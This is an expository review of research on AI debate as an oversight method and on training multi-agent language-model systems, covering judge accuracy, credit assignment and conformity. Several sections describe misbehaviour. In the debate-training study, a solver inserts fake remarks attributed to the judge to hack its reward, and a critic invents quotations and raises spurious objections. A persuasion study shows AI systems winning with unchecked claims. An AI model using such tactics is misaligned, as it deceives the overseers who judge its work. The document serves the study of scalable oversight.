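In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges. The judges answered before and after the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but people still chose the wrong one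 of two answers more than 40% of the time. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help the model too.

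### Training with a weaker judge

None of these tests trained the debaters, who can learn the judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) The same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

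To train a turn, the procedure kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of that turn. All the versions therefore responded to the same transcript, which avoids the unfair comparison between roles that ruled out GRPO for OMAR.

For comparison, the team trained Alice alone with the same judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake remarks attributed to the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

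With Bob as a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% Alice reached alone. A model rewarded with the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. These figures come from four training runs with debate, three without it and one with the correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

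The zero-sum reward discouraged Bob from admitting that a solution was correct. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but if he did and all eight votes went to Alice, he earned nothing, whereas a petty objection that won one vote earned him 0.125. By late in training he rarely conceded, whether or not his instructions asked for honesty. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it also stops Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters without such restrictions will usually teach them to exploit the judge. In a similar experiment they discuss, the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

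The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy was nearly as high as in debates with the normal judge and no reply. Replies didn't help with the normal judge, as in the studies by Arnesen and Elasky. They may matter mainly when the judge can't check a criticism without help.

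Another result bears directly on the claim that lying is harder. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob to tell the judge truthfully whether Alice's answer was right, and rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict. Bob learned to recognise correct answers well when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly at convincing this judge of the truth.

### Flaws too well hidden to find

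In the example with prime numbers, Bob could always find the half with the wrong count, but a real debater may not have the computing power to do so. The 2018 proposal assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

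A dishonest debater can still make an argument whose flaw nobody can find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, of which 99 are true and one is false, and neither she nor Bob can feasibly work out which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but he has no error to show the judge. This undermines the claim that lies are easy to refute, because Alice can build the argument more easily than Bob can find its flaw.

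*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to solve any of them. In the example, he can give every claim 99%. He then expects one false claim among the hundred, which is enough to doubt a conclusion that needs all of them. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is wrong, but she can't tell the false claim from the others either. The proof relies on this computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible calculation can tell the true claims from the false ones.

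The method can also put an honest prover at a disadvantage. If Bob assigns a 99% probability to each of 100 true claims, he still expects one to be false, so small errors in his estimates add up to serious doubt about a correct conclusion.

The proof concerns idealised players. In the first attempt to train real ones, Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in this game on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. The game failed even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, and they describe the failure as a problem of misaligned incentives.

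### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Debate also has to work when AI systems can persuade the judge of false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) measured how far a written conversation changed people's views on British policy questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for bonuses. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than that.

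Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI systems to a human pace and length, the systems only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

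Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In each conversation, one persuader argued unopposed, so the experiment resembles consultancy. It is strong evidence against letting a person judge a persuasive AI system's case without hearing an opponent, and against relying on a human debater to be that opponent. It doesn't test what happens when two equally persuasive systems disagree.

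A simple model shows what equal strength can achieve. Suppose the judge's probability for the true answer is

p = σ(t + s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is the persuasive skill of the side defending the truth, s₂ is the skill of the other side, and t is whatever advantage comes from being right. If t is 0.5 and a liar with a skill of 2 speaks unopposed, p is σ(−1.5), or 18%. Against an honest opponent of the same skill, the two skills cancel and p rises to 62%. But if t is zero, p is 50% no matter how good the debaters are, and if judges find the false answer more appealing, so that t is −0.5, p is 38%. Equal opponents cancel each other's skill, but they don't give the truth an advantage.

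How much truth helps a debater depends on the environment. In the debates about stories, the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill, probably because verified quotations gave it evidence that the other side couldn't invent. If judges can't recognise false claims, as Hackenburg's participants mostly couldn't, a debater can invent them faster than an opponent can refute them. Word limits reduce the number of claims but don't make the remaining ones true. Debaters that share weights aren't always equally strong, since Bob dominated Alice until he had a word limit.

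The policy questions in Hackenburg's study also have no answer key. If Ana, Ben and Cai listened to a debate about speed limits, they might learn about objections they hadn't considered. But where they disagree about what matters, a win would show only that the debater had persuaded them, and rewarding wins would not train the debater to look for a limit that all three could accept.

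## Several agents solve one problem and share the credit

Agents can discuss a problem as a team and earn a reward when the group's answer is right, whereas in a debate one agent's reward rises when the other's falls. If the problem has a known answer, as most mathematics exercises do, a program can check the result without a judge. The only principal is the person who asked the question. The difficulty is assigning credit among the agents, because a correct group answer doesn't show which of them contributed to it.

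The simplest way to share credit is to give every agent the group's reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of ten agents' contributions, which vary independently and by the same amount. Each agent's own contribution then accounts for a tenth of the variation in its reward, and the rest comes from its teammates. Over enough episodes, the teammates' part averages out and the agent learns what helps. But larger teams need more episodes, and an agent that did nothing gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem.

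### Persist, refine or concede

Yang and Thomason (2025), in *Learning to Deliberate*, had three language-model agents answer a question and discuss it for three rounds. In each round, every agent takes one of three actions:

- Persist: keep its answer and defend it.
- Refine: look for mistakes in its own solution and revise it.
- Concede: adopt another agent's solution.

A small separate network chooses the action, and training changes only this network, not the language model that writes the solutions. The network receives a short summary of each agent's position instead of the arguments themselves. The summary contains the agent's answer, features of its reasoning such as the number of steps, its stated confidence, and a verdict on whether the solution is correct. The same language model produces this verdict when prompted to check the work.

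The network first learns by imitating the best actions, which the team worked out from the known solutions. The team then runs the network on questions and stores the situations that arise and the rewards of the possible actions. Reinforcement learning uses only this stored data. The agents' partners therefore don't change during training, but the network never practises with partners that have learned as much as it has.

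### A reward for making a difference

The reward for an action is

r = (own answer after − own answer before) + (group with the agent − group without it)

where each term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the group decides by majority vote and a tie counts as wrong. Agent 1 moves from a wrong answer to the right one, agent 2 is right throughout and agent 3 is wrong throughout.

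| Agent | Before | After | Change in own answer | Difference to the group | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 vote for the right answer and agent 3 votes for a wrong one, so the group is right by two votes to one. Removing either agent 1 or agent 2 would leave a tie, which counts as wrong. If agent 3 were removed, the group would still be right.

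If all three agents are right throughout, removing any one of them still leaves two right votes, and no agent has changed its answer. Every reward is therefore 0, even though the group's correct majority is as secure as it can be.

An agent can still learn to keep a right answer, because training compares the actions open to it in the same situation. When all three agents are right, persisting earns 0, while switching to a wrong answer earns −1. The first half of the reward also gives a wrong agent a reason to correct itself when its two teammates are right and its vote isn't needed. Without that half, it would earn 0 whatever it did.

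The reward can still create a conflict between agents. Suppose agent 3 in the table also corrects itself. Its reward rises from 0 to 1, but agent 1's falls from 2 to 1 and agent 2's from 1 to 0, because neither is now essential to the majority. The total falls from 3 to 2. Yang and Thomason define the group's goal as the largest possible sum of the agents' rewards, so by that measure the group does better if agent 3 stays wrong. An agent trained to maximise its rewards over a whole discussion could learn to leave a teammate's mistake alone. Yang and Thomason's training seems to limit this risk by scoring each agent's choice of action separately.

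The reward can also credit the wrong agent. Suppose agent 2 has the right answer from the start and the other two agents switch to it. Those two each earn 1 for correcting their answers, and agent 2, which supplied the right answer, earns 0. Removing agent 2's vote from the final count doesn't remove its influence on the other votes. To remove that influence, the designer would have to rerun the discussion without agent 2.

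The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, solves the problem of the unrewarded majority. It averages the difference an agent makes by joining the team over every order in which the team could have assembled. If all three agents are right, the first to join produces a right answer and the others change nothing, so each gets one third. For the group in the table, the values are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Agent 3's value is negative because its wrong vote sometimes turns a right answer into a tie. Both sets of values add up to 1, so the agents share exactly the group's reward. But the calculation requires the result for every possible team, and the number of teams rises from 7 with three agents to more than a million with twenty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method that estimates the values by sampling.

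### Learning from ranks

Yang and Thomason's training algorithm, SoftRankPO, uses only the order of the rewards. If there are K possible actions and the worst has rank 0, each action first gets

p = ((rank + ½) / K)^τ

where τ controls how strongly the algorithm separates good actions from bad ones. The algorithm then converts p into the corresponding point on a bell curve, subtracts the mean of these points and divides by their standard deviation. With three actions and τ at 1, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. They are the same for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as for rewards of 0, 0.1 and 10. For the second set, GRPO would give −0.72, −0.70 and +1.41, which hardly separates the middle action from the worst.

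Yang and Thomason argue that this protects training from rewards that vary by orders of magnitude between questions. But the reward they define can take only five values, from −2 to 2, so it can't vary that much. Ties should also be common, but their result about the spread of the advantages assumes there are none.

They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH, AMC and AIME), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The table gives the average accuracy over all six benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B.

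| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 45.17% |
| One model, most common of several answers | 49.09% |
| Best existing multi-agent method | 51.99% |
| Deliberation, imitation only | 52.09% |
| Deliberation, then PPO | 50.85% |
| Deliberation, then GRPO | 54.40% |
| Deliberation, then SoftRankPO | 55.37% |

The method beats six multi-agent methods by 4 to 5 points according to the paper's abstract, but its lead over the best of them is 3.4 points. Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement over imitation, and ranking added about one point.

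Self-consistency means taking the most common of several answers from one model. On GSM8K, deliberation beat self-consistency by 26 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 6 points with the 8-billion-parameter one, but by only about 1 point with the larger of two Qwen models, which was already right 93% of the time. It isn't clear whether the single model was given the same amount of computation. Deliberation used 30% fewer tokens than the debate method, but the published token counts don't include self-consistency, so they don't show how many answers one model could have produced with the same number of tokens.

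The trained agents mostly kept their answers. The share of "persist" actions rose from 19.1% after imitation to 78.8% after reinforcement learning. Yang and Thomason see this as evidence that the agents had learned when to trust their own answers. It may also result from the reward, since an agent that is usually right has more to lose than to gain by revising its answer. If every agent always persisted, the discussion would amount to a vote on their first answers, and whether discussion can do better than such a vote is a separate question.

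### The lazy agent

An agent may also keep quiet because its partner does all the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this in ReMA, an earlier method in which two agents take turns. A planner breaks the problem into steps and checks progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both use the same weights with different instructions. ReMA trains them with a version of GRPO that gives every turn in a dialogue the same advantage, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoner often sent blank messages or repeated the planner's words.

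Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions hardly changed, the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

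Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two dialogues begin the same way and both reach the right answer with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after six. Each turn of the short dialogue then counts 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short one three times as strongly per turn. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent were shorter, so their turns were reinforced more strongly.

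The bias towards short dialogues applies only to successful ones. If both dialogues fail with an advantage of −1, each turn counts −1/2 in the short dialogue and −1/6 in the long one, so training discourages the short dialogue more. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter dialogue receives the smaller penalty, but their formula implies the opposite.

Removing the division helped but wasn't enough, and the shared reward is a likely reason. A blank message gets the same credit as the plan that solved the problem. Once the planner can solve most problems alone, the reasoner's effort barely changes the reward, so training does little to encourage it.

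The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, therefore adds two more terms to each message's advantage:

outcome + α × influence + β × restart

where α and β are weights. The influence term measures how much a message changes the probability of the next one. Since a single example is unreliable, the method averages the result over messages with similar meanings from several attempts. The restart term deals with a side effect. Longer dialogues give the reasoner more chances to get stuck on an early mistake, so Zhang and colleagues let it discard its earlier messages and begin again. A restart earns 1 if hiding those messages makes the model more confident in a final answer that is right, or less confident in one that is wrong. In the opposite cases it earns −1.

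The next table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests with two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, prompted only | 50.24% | 55.41% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.43% | 62.49% |

ReMA did worse than one agent trained alone, but with the remedy it did better. With the smaller model, it then beat the single agent on all seven tests. Each part of the remedy contributed. On one competition test, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% with the division by turns restored, to 52.5% without the influence term, and to 57.5% without restarts. The remedy also made training more stable, whereas the original ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

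Comparing the team with a trained single agent is a stronger test than comparing it with a model that was only prompted, and every method had one attempt per question. But the team's attempt is a whole dialogue, which can use far more text than one agent's solution, so the comparison doesn't show that two agents do better with the same amount of computing.

The influence term also doesn't measure whether a change helped, and a misleading instruction can change the next message as much as a good one can. Only the reward for the final answer discourages an agent from gaining influence by confusing its partner.

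### Training agents together

In *Learning to Deliberate* the language models stay fixed, and ReMA's two agents share one set of weights. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several language models together. Each model answers a question independently, then revises its answer after reading the others'.

Park and colleagues use a small game to explain why training one agent with a fixed partner may not be enough. In each turn, an agent either works independently, which gives it a better chance of being right immediately, or collaborates by contributing a partial idea. If the agents collaborate enough, both earn the full reward. Suppose working independently is worth 0.6, collaborating is worth 0.4 and joint success is worth 1. In the simplest version of the game, an agent with a fixed partner should collaborate only if

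(1 − 0.6) × π ≥ 0.6 − 0.4

where π is the probability that the partner collaborates. The agent therefore needs a partner who does so at least half the time. With a less helpful partner, it learns to work alone. But if both agents learn, the same payoffs lead them to collaborate, according to the paper's analysis. In simulations with 10 or 20 turns, an agent trained with a fixed partner avoided collaboration even when that partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time.

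Agents trained together may develop private conventions, as the self-play cooks did. This matters less if they will only work with each other.

A verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward for its present answer is

R = (v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

where v₀ is the score of that answer, v₁ is the average score of all the agents' answers one turn later, v₂ is the average two turns later, and γ is the discount. Suppose there are two turns and γ is 1. If an agent's first answer scores 0.4 and the group averages 0.8 in the second turn, the agent's first turn earns 0.6. If that answer misled the others and the group averaged only 0.3, it would earn 0.35. An incomplete answer can therefore earn credit by helping someone else. In the last turn, only the agent's own score counts, so it can't rely on its partner's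 answer.

In 2025, Shuo Liu, Christopher Amato and colleagues introduced MAGRPO, which gives all the agents the same reward for their joint result. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that MAGRPO compares this reward with the average of a group of samples, as GRPO does. Training uses all the agents' results, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own prompt. According to *History Matters* (2026), MAGRPO's tasks involve writing and coding over several turns.

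The choice between individual and joint rewards depends on whether each agent's output can be scored separately. In MAPoRL, every agent answers the same question, so the verifier can score each answer. If one agent writes a helper function and another writes the program that uses it, only the finished program is tested, so a joint reward is the natural choice. But if the second agent ignores a broken helper function and writes everything itself, both agents get full credit, so the first can become a lazy agent.

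MAGRPO also needs comparable attempts, as GRPO does, and *MAS-OPD* (2026) notes that standard GRPO ignores how repeated discussions diverge. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups the samples by agent and turn instead. On planning tasks, it reports accuracies of 96.0% to 99.5%, compared with 14% to 47% for reinforcement learning with one agent. Its average gains were 3.87% to 7.62% in coding and 9.0% to 17.93% in mathematics. The planning result is the strongest evidence here that a trained team can do something a trained individual can't, although the accuracies don't show how much computing the team and the individual each used.

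### What Maestro and TRACER credit

*MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trains only a central agent, which reads candidate solutions from several untrained agents, writes a justification and selects one. The words that state the choice receive credit when the selected answer is right. A separate term trains the agent to rank justifications for right answers above justifications for wrong ones, so that a long or fluent explanation doesn't get the credit for a good choice. *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposer that writes answers and a reviewer that judges them. Each receives 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a reviewer that rejects a correct answer loses credit even if the proposer keeps the answer and the group succeeds. TRACER also assigns credit for the decision to speak or stay silent. If the current answer is right and a new one would be wrong, staying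 silent receives 1 and speaking receives −1, which makes the proposer more likely to stay silent at the same stage of a similar discussion.

### One agent with the same budget

*TRACER* reports the accuracy of several methods and the resources they use. Li and colleagues trained all the trainable methods on GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two columns show the resources used per GSM8K question.

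| Method | GSM8K | Average of three tests | Tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, prompted to reason step by step | 91.6% | 67.8% | 1,355 | 1 |
| One agent, most common of ten answers | 92.4% | 62.4% | 13,551 | 10 |
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 88.3% | 46.5% | 252 | 1 |
| MAPoRL | 83.9% | 38.2% | 2,099 | 4 |
| MAGRPO | 69.6% | 34.7% | 1,297 | 4 |
| TRACER | 89.0% | 61.9% | 1,014 | 3 |

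TRACER was the best of the trained methods, but the untrained agent, using a single call, was more accurate on average. With Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, the untrained agent averaged 52.2% and TRACER 50.3%.

On GSM8K, TRACER beat the single agent trained with GRPO by less than one point and used four times as many tokens. With that many tokens, the single agent could have produced four answers and taken a vote. MAPoRL used about eight times as many tokens as the single agent and MAGRPO about five times, and both were less accurate. Training also contributed little to TRACER's result with Qwen, since the same discussion procedure without training scored 88.5%.

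These results are weak evidence against the other methods. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and their MAGRPO runs with Qwen compared only two attempts at a time, so under GRPO a large difference in reward had the same effect as a small one. The averages are also misleading. The agent trained with GRPO scored 3.4% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably often failed to name an option. Training on school mathematics alone may have damaged the models' ability to answer other kinds of question, whether they worked in teams or alone.

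Maestro's comparison with self-consistency doesn't separate the benefit of a team from the benefit of many samples and a trained selector. In its main experiments, three agents each write three solutions in each of three rounds, or 27 in all, and a central agent compares them. With Llama-8B, the trained system scored 89.3% on GSM8K, compared with 80.8% for self-consistency. Maestro scored 87.0% even before training, so most of its lead came from the procedure and the additional computing. The agents that write the solutions are untrained copies of one model, so a fair test would draw 27 solutions from that model directly and train the same central agent to choose among them.

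Results from different papers can't fill these gaps. *Learning to Deliberate* and *MAESTRO* come from the same university and share two authors, and both report scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without any special method. The model scores about 73% on GSM8K in both papers, but 66.9% on MATH in one and 42.9% in the other. That difference is several times larger than either method's reported gains over its best competitor.

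### Few methods divide credit among agents

Research on credit assignment mostly concerns single agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work up to July 2026 and counts 56 methods whose main contribution is a way of assigning credit when training language models. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern either agents that act over many turns or a mixture of settings, and only 4 concern several agents.

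The count depends on what the survey includes. None of the six main methods described here is among its four, and adding all six would raise the count to at most 10 out of 62, which is still a small share. Of the survey's four, M-GRPO separates a main agent's credit from that of its subagents, which matters most when one agent assigns the work. SHARP estimates Shapley values from sampled teams, and MAPPA has an AI evaluator score each action. Dr. MAS normalises advantages separately for each agent, as MARSHAL does.

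Zhang also sets a stricter standard for claiming that an action caused a success. The experimenter has to restore the exact situation from just before the action, try an alternative and let both versions continue under the same conditions. Deleting a vote doesn't meet this standard because the agent's influence on its teammates remains. Hiding a message doesn't meet it either, because that shows how the next message would change but not whether the group would still have found the answer.

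Meeting the standard would take a lot of computation. With three agents and three rounds, testing one alternative to every action takes nine new continuations per question, and reliable estimates need several of each because language models don't always give the same reply. Developers therefore use substitutes that need less computation, but they could check a substitute by running the full comparison on a small sample of questions. Repeating the training run is a more basic check, but only 9 of the 27 papers on agents or multi-agent systems that Zhang audited in detail report doing so. Where a paper reports only one run, a gain of a point or two may be due to chance.

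## Learning from other agents' answers without giving in to them

Discussion makes a group more accurate only if agents with wrong answers change them more often than agents with right answers do. An agent that reads its teammates' answers may notice its own mistake. It may also show conformity, changing its answer because others disagree, without a good reason to think they are right. An agent that never changes its answer avoids conformity but learns nothing from the others.

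### A quiz with misleading players

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, measured both kinds of change with a multiple-choice quiz called KAIROS. The model first answers each of 3,000 questions alone. It then sees the question again, together with answers from three to six simulated players. A program chooses each player's answer at random from three types:

- the model's own answer;
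- a different wrong answer that the model finds plausible;
- the correct answer if the model was wrong, or the least plausible wrong answer if it was right.

The prompt also shows four earlier rounds, in which the players agreed with the model between 0% and 100% of the time. Song and colleagues call this rate the level of trust, but it measures rapport more than reliability, because a player who repeats the model's answers earns trust whether or not those answers are right.

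Resistance here means the share of right answers that a model keeps, and utility means the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Resistance ranged from 64% for the smaller of two Llama models to 74% for the largest of three Qwen models, so the models abandoned roughly a quarter to a third of their right answers.

Rapport made models more easily swayed by other players, whether those players were right or wrong. When players backed a plausible wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its right answer 67.5% of the time if those players had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. When players offered the correct answer, the model corrected its mistake 67.1% of the time without rapport and 72.5% with it.

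Larger models resisted better but lost more accuracy, partly because they had more right answers to lose. A model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and abandons a tenth of them loses 8, so it has to correct 40% of its 20 mistakes to break even. Song and colleagues write that losses exceeded gains in all the models, but in their results the smallest Qwen model, before any training, became slightly more accurate in three of the four subject areas.

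Agreement is also less informative in the quiz than in most real groups. Each player is right a third of the time, whether or not the model is, so the number of players who agree with the model is no evidence of whether its answer is right. A model that ignored everyone would keep its original accuracy. The players' answers are useful only as suggestions to check.

### What reinforcement learning changed

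Song and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 other questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over five models and four subject areas. In the GRPO version shown here, training included the other players' answers and rewarded a correct final answer.

| Version | Alone | With the other players | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 57.1% | 52.4% | −4.7 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 54.1% | 45.1% | −9.0 points |
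| GRPO | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 points |

GRPO made the models better at answering questions, raising accuracy by about eight points in both settings, but the other players still lowered their accuracy by about as much as before. Rewarding the model for an internal debate between several "voices" didn't help. According to the abstract, the best training made models less robust to social influence than the original models, but the difference in the averages is tiny.

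Including players in the training prompts made some models' accuracy drop less when players were present. On a set of logic puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.5% alone and 65.3% with players after training without them. After training with them, it scored 76.7% alone and 74.3% with players. A developer who tested the two versions only without players would have chosen the one that did worse with them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't benefit in the same way. On programming and mathematics questions, the presence of players lowered its accuracy more after training with players than after training without them.

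### Practising the second round

KAIROS players state an answer, but teammates in a real discussion also give reasons. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a single model to solve problems alone and to revise its work after reading a different solution. The training uses mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The model attempts a problem eight times. Each right answer earns +1 and each wrong one −1. The procedure keeps only problems with both right and wrong attempts.
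2. It selects two of these attempts. One version picks them at random, and another takes an attempt with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. It builds a new prompt that contains the problem, one attempt as the model's own earlier reply, and the other as a solution from another agent. The prompt tells the model to list the points of conflict, find the exact errors, and either defend its answer or switch.
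4. The model writes eight second-round answers (four for the smallest model), which earn +1 or −1 in the same way.

The order of the two attempts is random, so if exactly one is right, a model that always keeps its own answer succeeds half the time, as does one that always gives in. To do better, the model has to work out which solution is sound. If neither is right, it has to find a third answer.

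Training computes advantages separately for each round instead of adding the two rewards together, then uses both sets of answers in the same update. For example, if three of the eight first attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.29, while six right answers out of eight in the second round get about +0.58 each. A first attempt gets no credit for what happens in the second round, so the model has no incentive to make a deliberate mistake that is easy to correct later.

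*MADA-RL* (2026) instead divides the work between generators, which write the first answers, and critics, which revise them. Self-debate has the advantage of requiring only one model.

### Results alone and in a group

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on the same collection of problems without the second round. At test time, five copies of a model answered independently, read one another's solutions and answered again. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for the version that pairs the two most common answers.

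| Model and training | One agent | Vote on five first answers | Vote after one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first round only | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, first round only | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, first round only | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

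After discussion, the largest model scored 8.0 points higher with self-debate training than without it. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points. The other 5.5 come from discussion, which raised accuracy by 4.9 points with the training but lowered it by 0.6 points without it.

The extra computation that self-debate requires probably doesn't explain the result. With 125 steps of self-debate training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% after discussion, compared with 52.9% for 200 steps of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues report that the shorter run also used fewer resources overall.

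The skill didn't depend entirely on partners having the same training. When two of the five 4-billion-parameter agents had trained without the second round, discussion still added 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 when all five had trained with it. Agents built on different base models would be a harder test, because these five all started from the same one.

On some tests the differences amount to a few problems. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 28.3% to 36.0% on the 2024 edition means it solved a little over two more problems, averaged over five runs.

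### How much of the gain is voting

Without self-debate training, discussion improved very little on a vote on the first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had found the same pattern more widely in *Debate or Vote*, which studied multi-agent debate. In this kind of debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge and no assigned sides. Earlier studies often compared it with a single agent, which doesn't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers.

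Choi and colleagues separated the two by taking a vote before any discussion. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests for five agents that all see one another's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

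Voting alone did better than discussion, although discussion appears to help if you compare only the first and third rows. With the Qwen model, a vote on the first answers to arithmetic problems was right 99% of the time, and two rounds of discussion reduced this to 76%. Discussion did better in some cases, such as on medical questions, where agents with different professional roles reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

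Voting also takes less computation, since five agents who answer and then hold two rounds of discussion write 15 answers instead of five. Self-debate's discussions use ten answers. Liu and colleagues don't report a vote on ten, but they do report votes on 32 separate answers for three of the tests. With the trained 8-billion-parameter model, these votes beat the discussion on all three, for example by 43.4% to 37.9% on AIME 2024. Voting on more answers can therefore beat a short discussion, but these results don't show which is better with the same amount of computation.

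### The martingale result

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. When it receives another agent's answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones, so it is right 60% of the time. It listens to a partner who is also right 60% of the time. If the partner gives the right answer, the agent's share for that answer rises to 7/11, or 63.6%. If not, it falls to 6/11, or 54.5%. The expected value is

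0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

According to the theorem, if an agent's partners are on average as likely to be right as it is, a round of discussion may raise or lower its confidence in the right answer, but on average its chance of being right stays the same. In mathematical terms, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale. More rounds don't change the agent's average chance of being right, and Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

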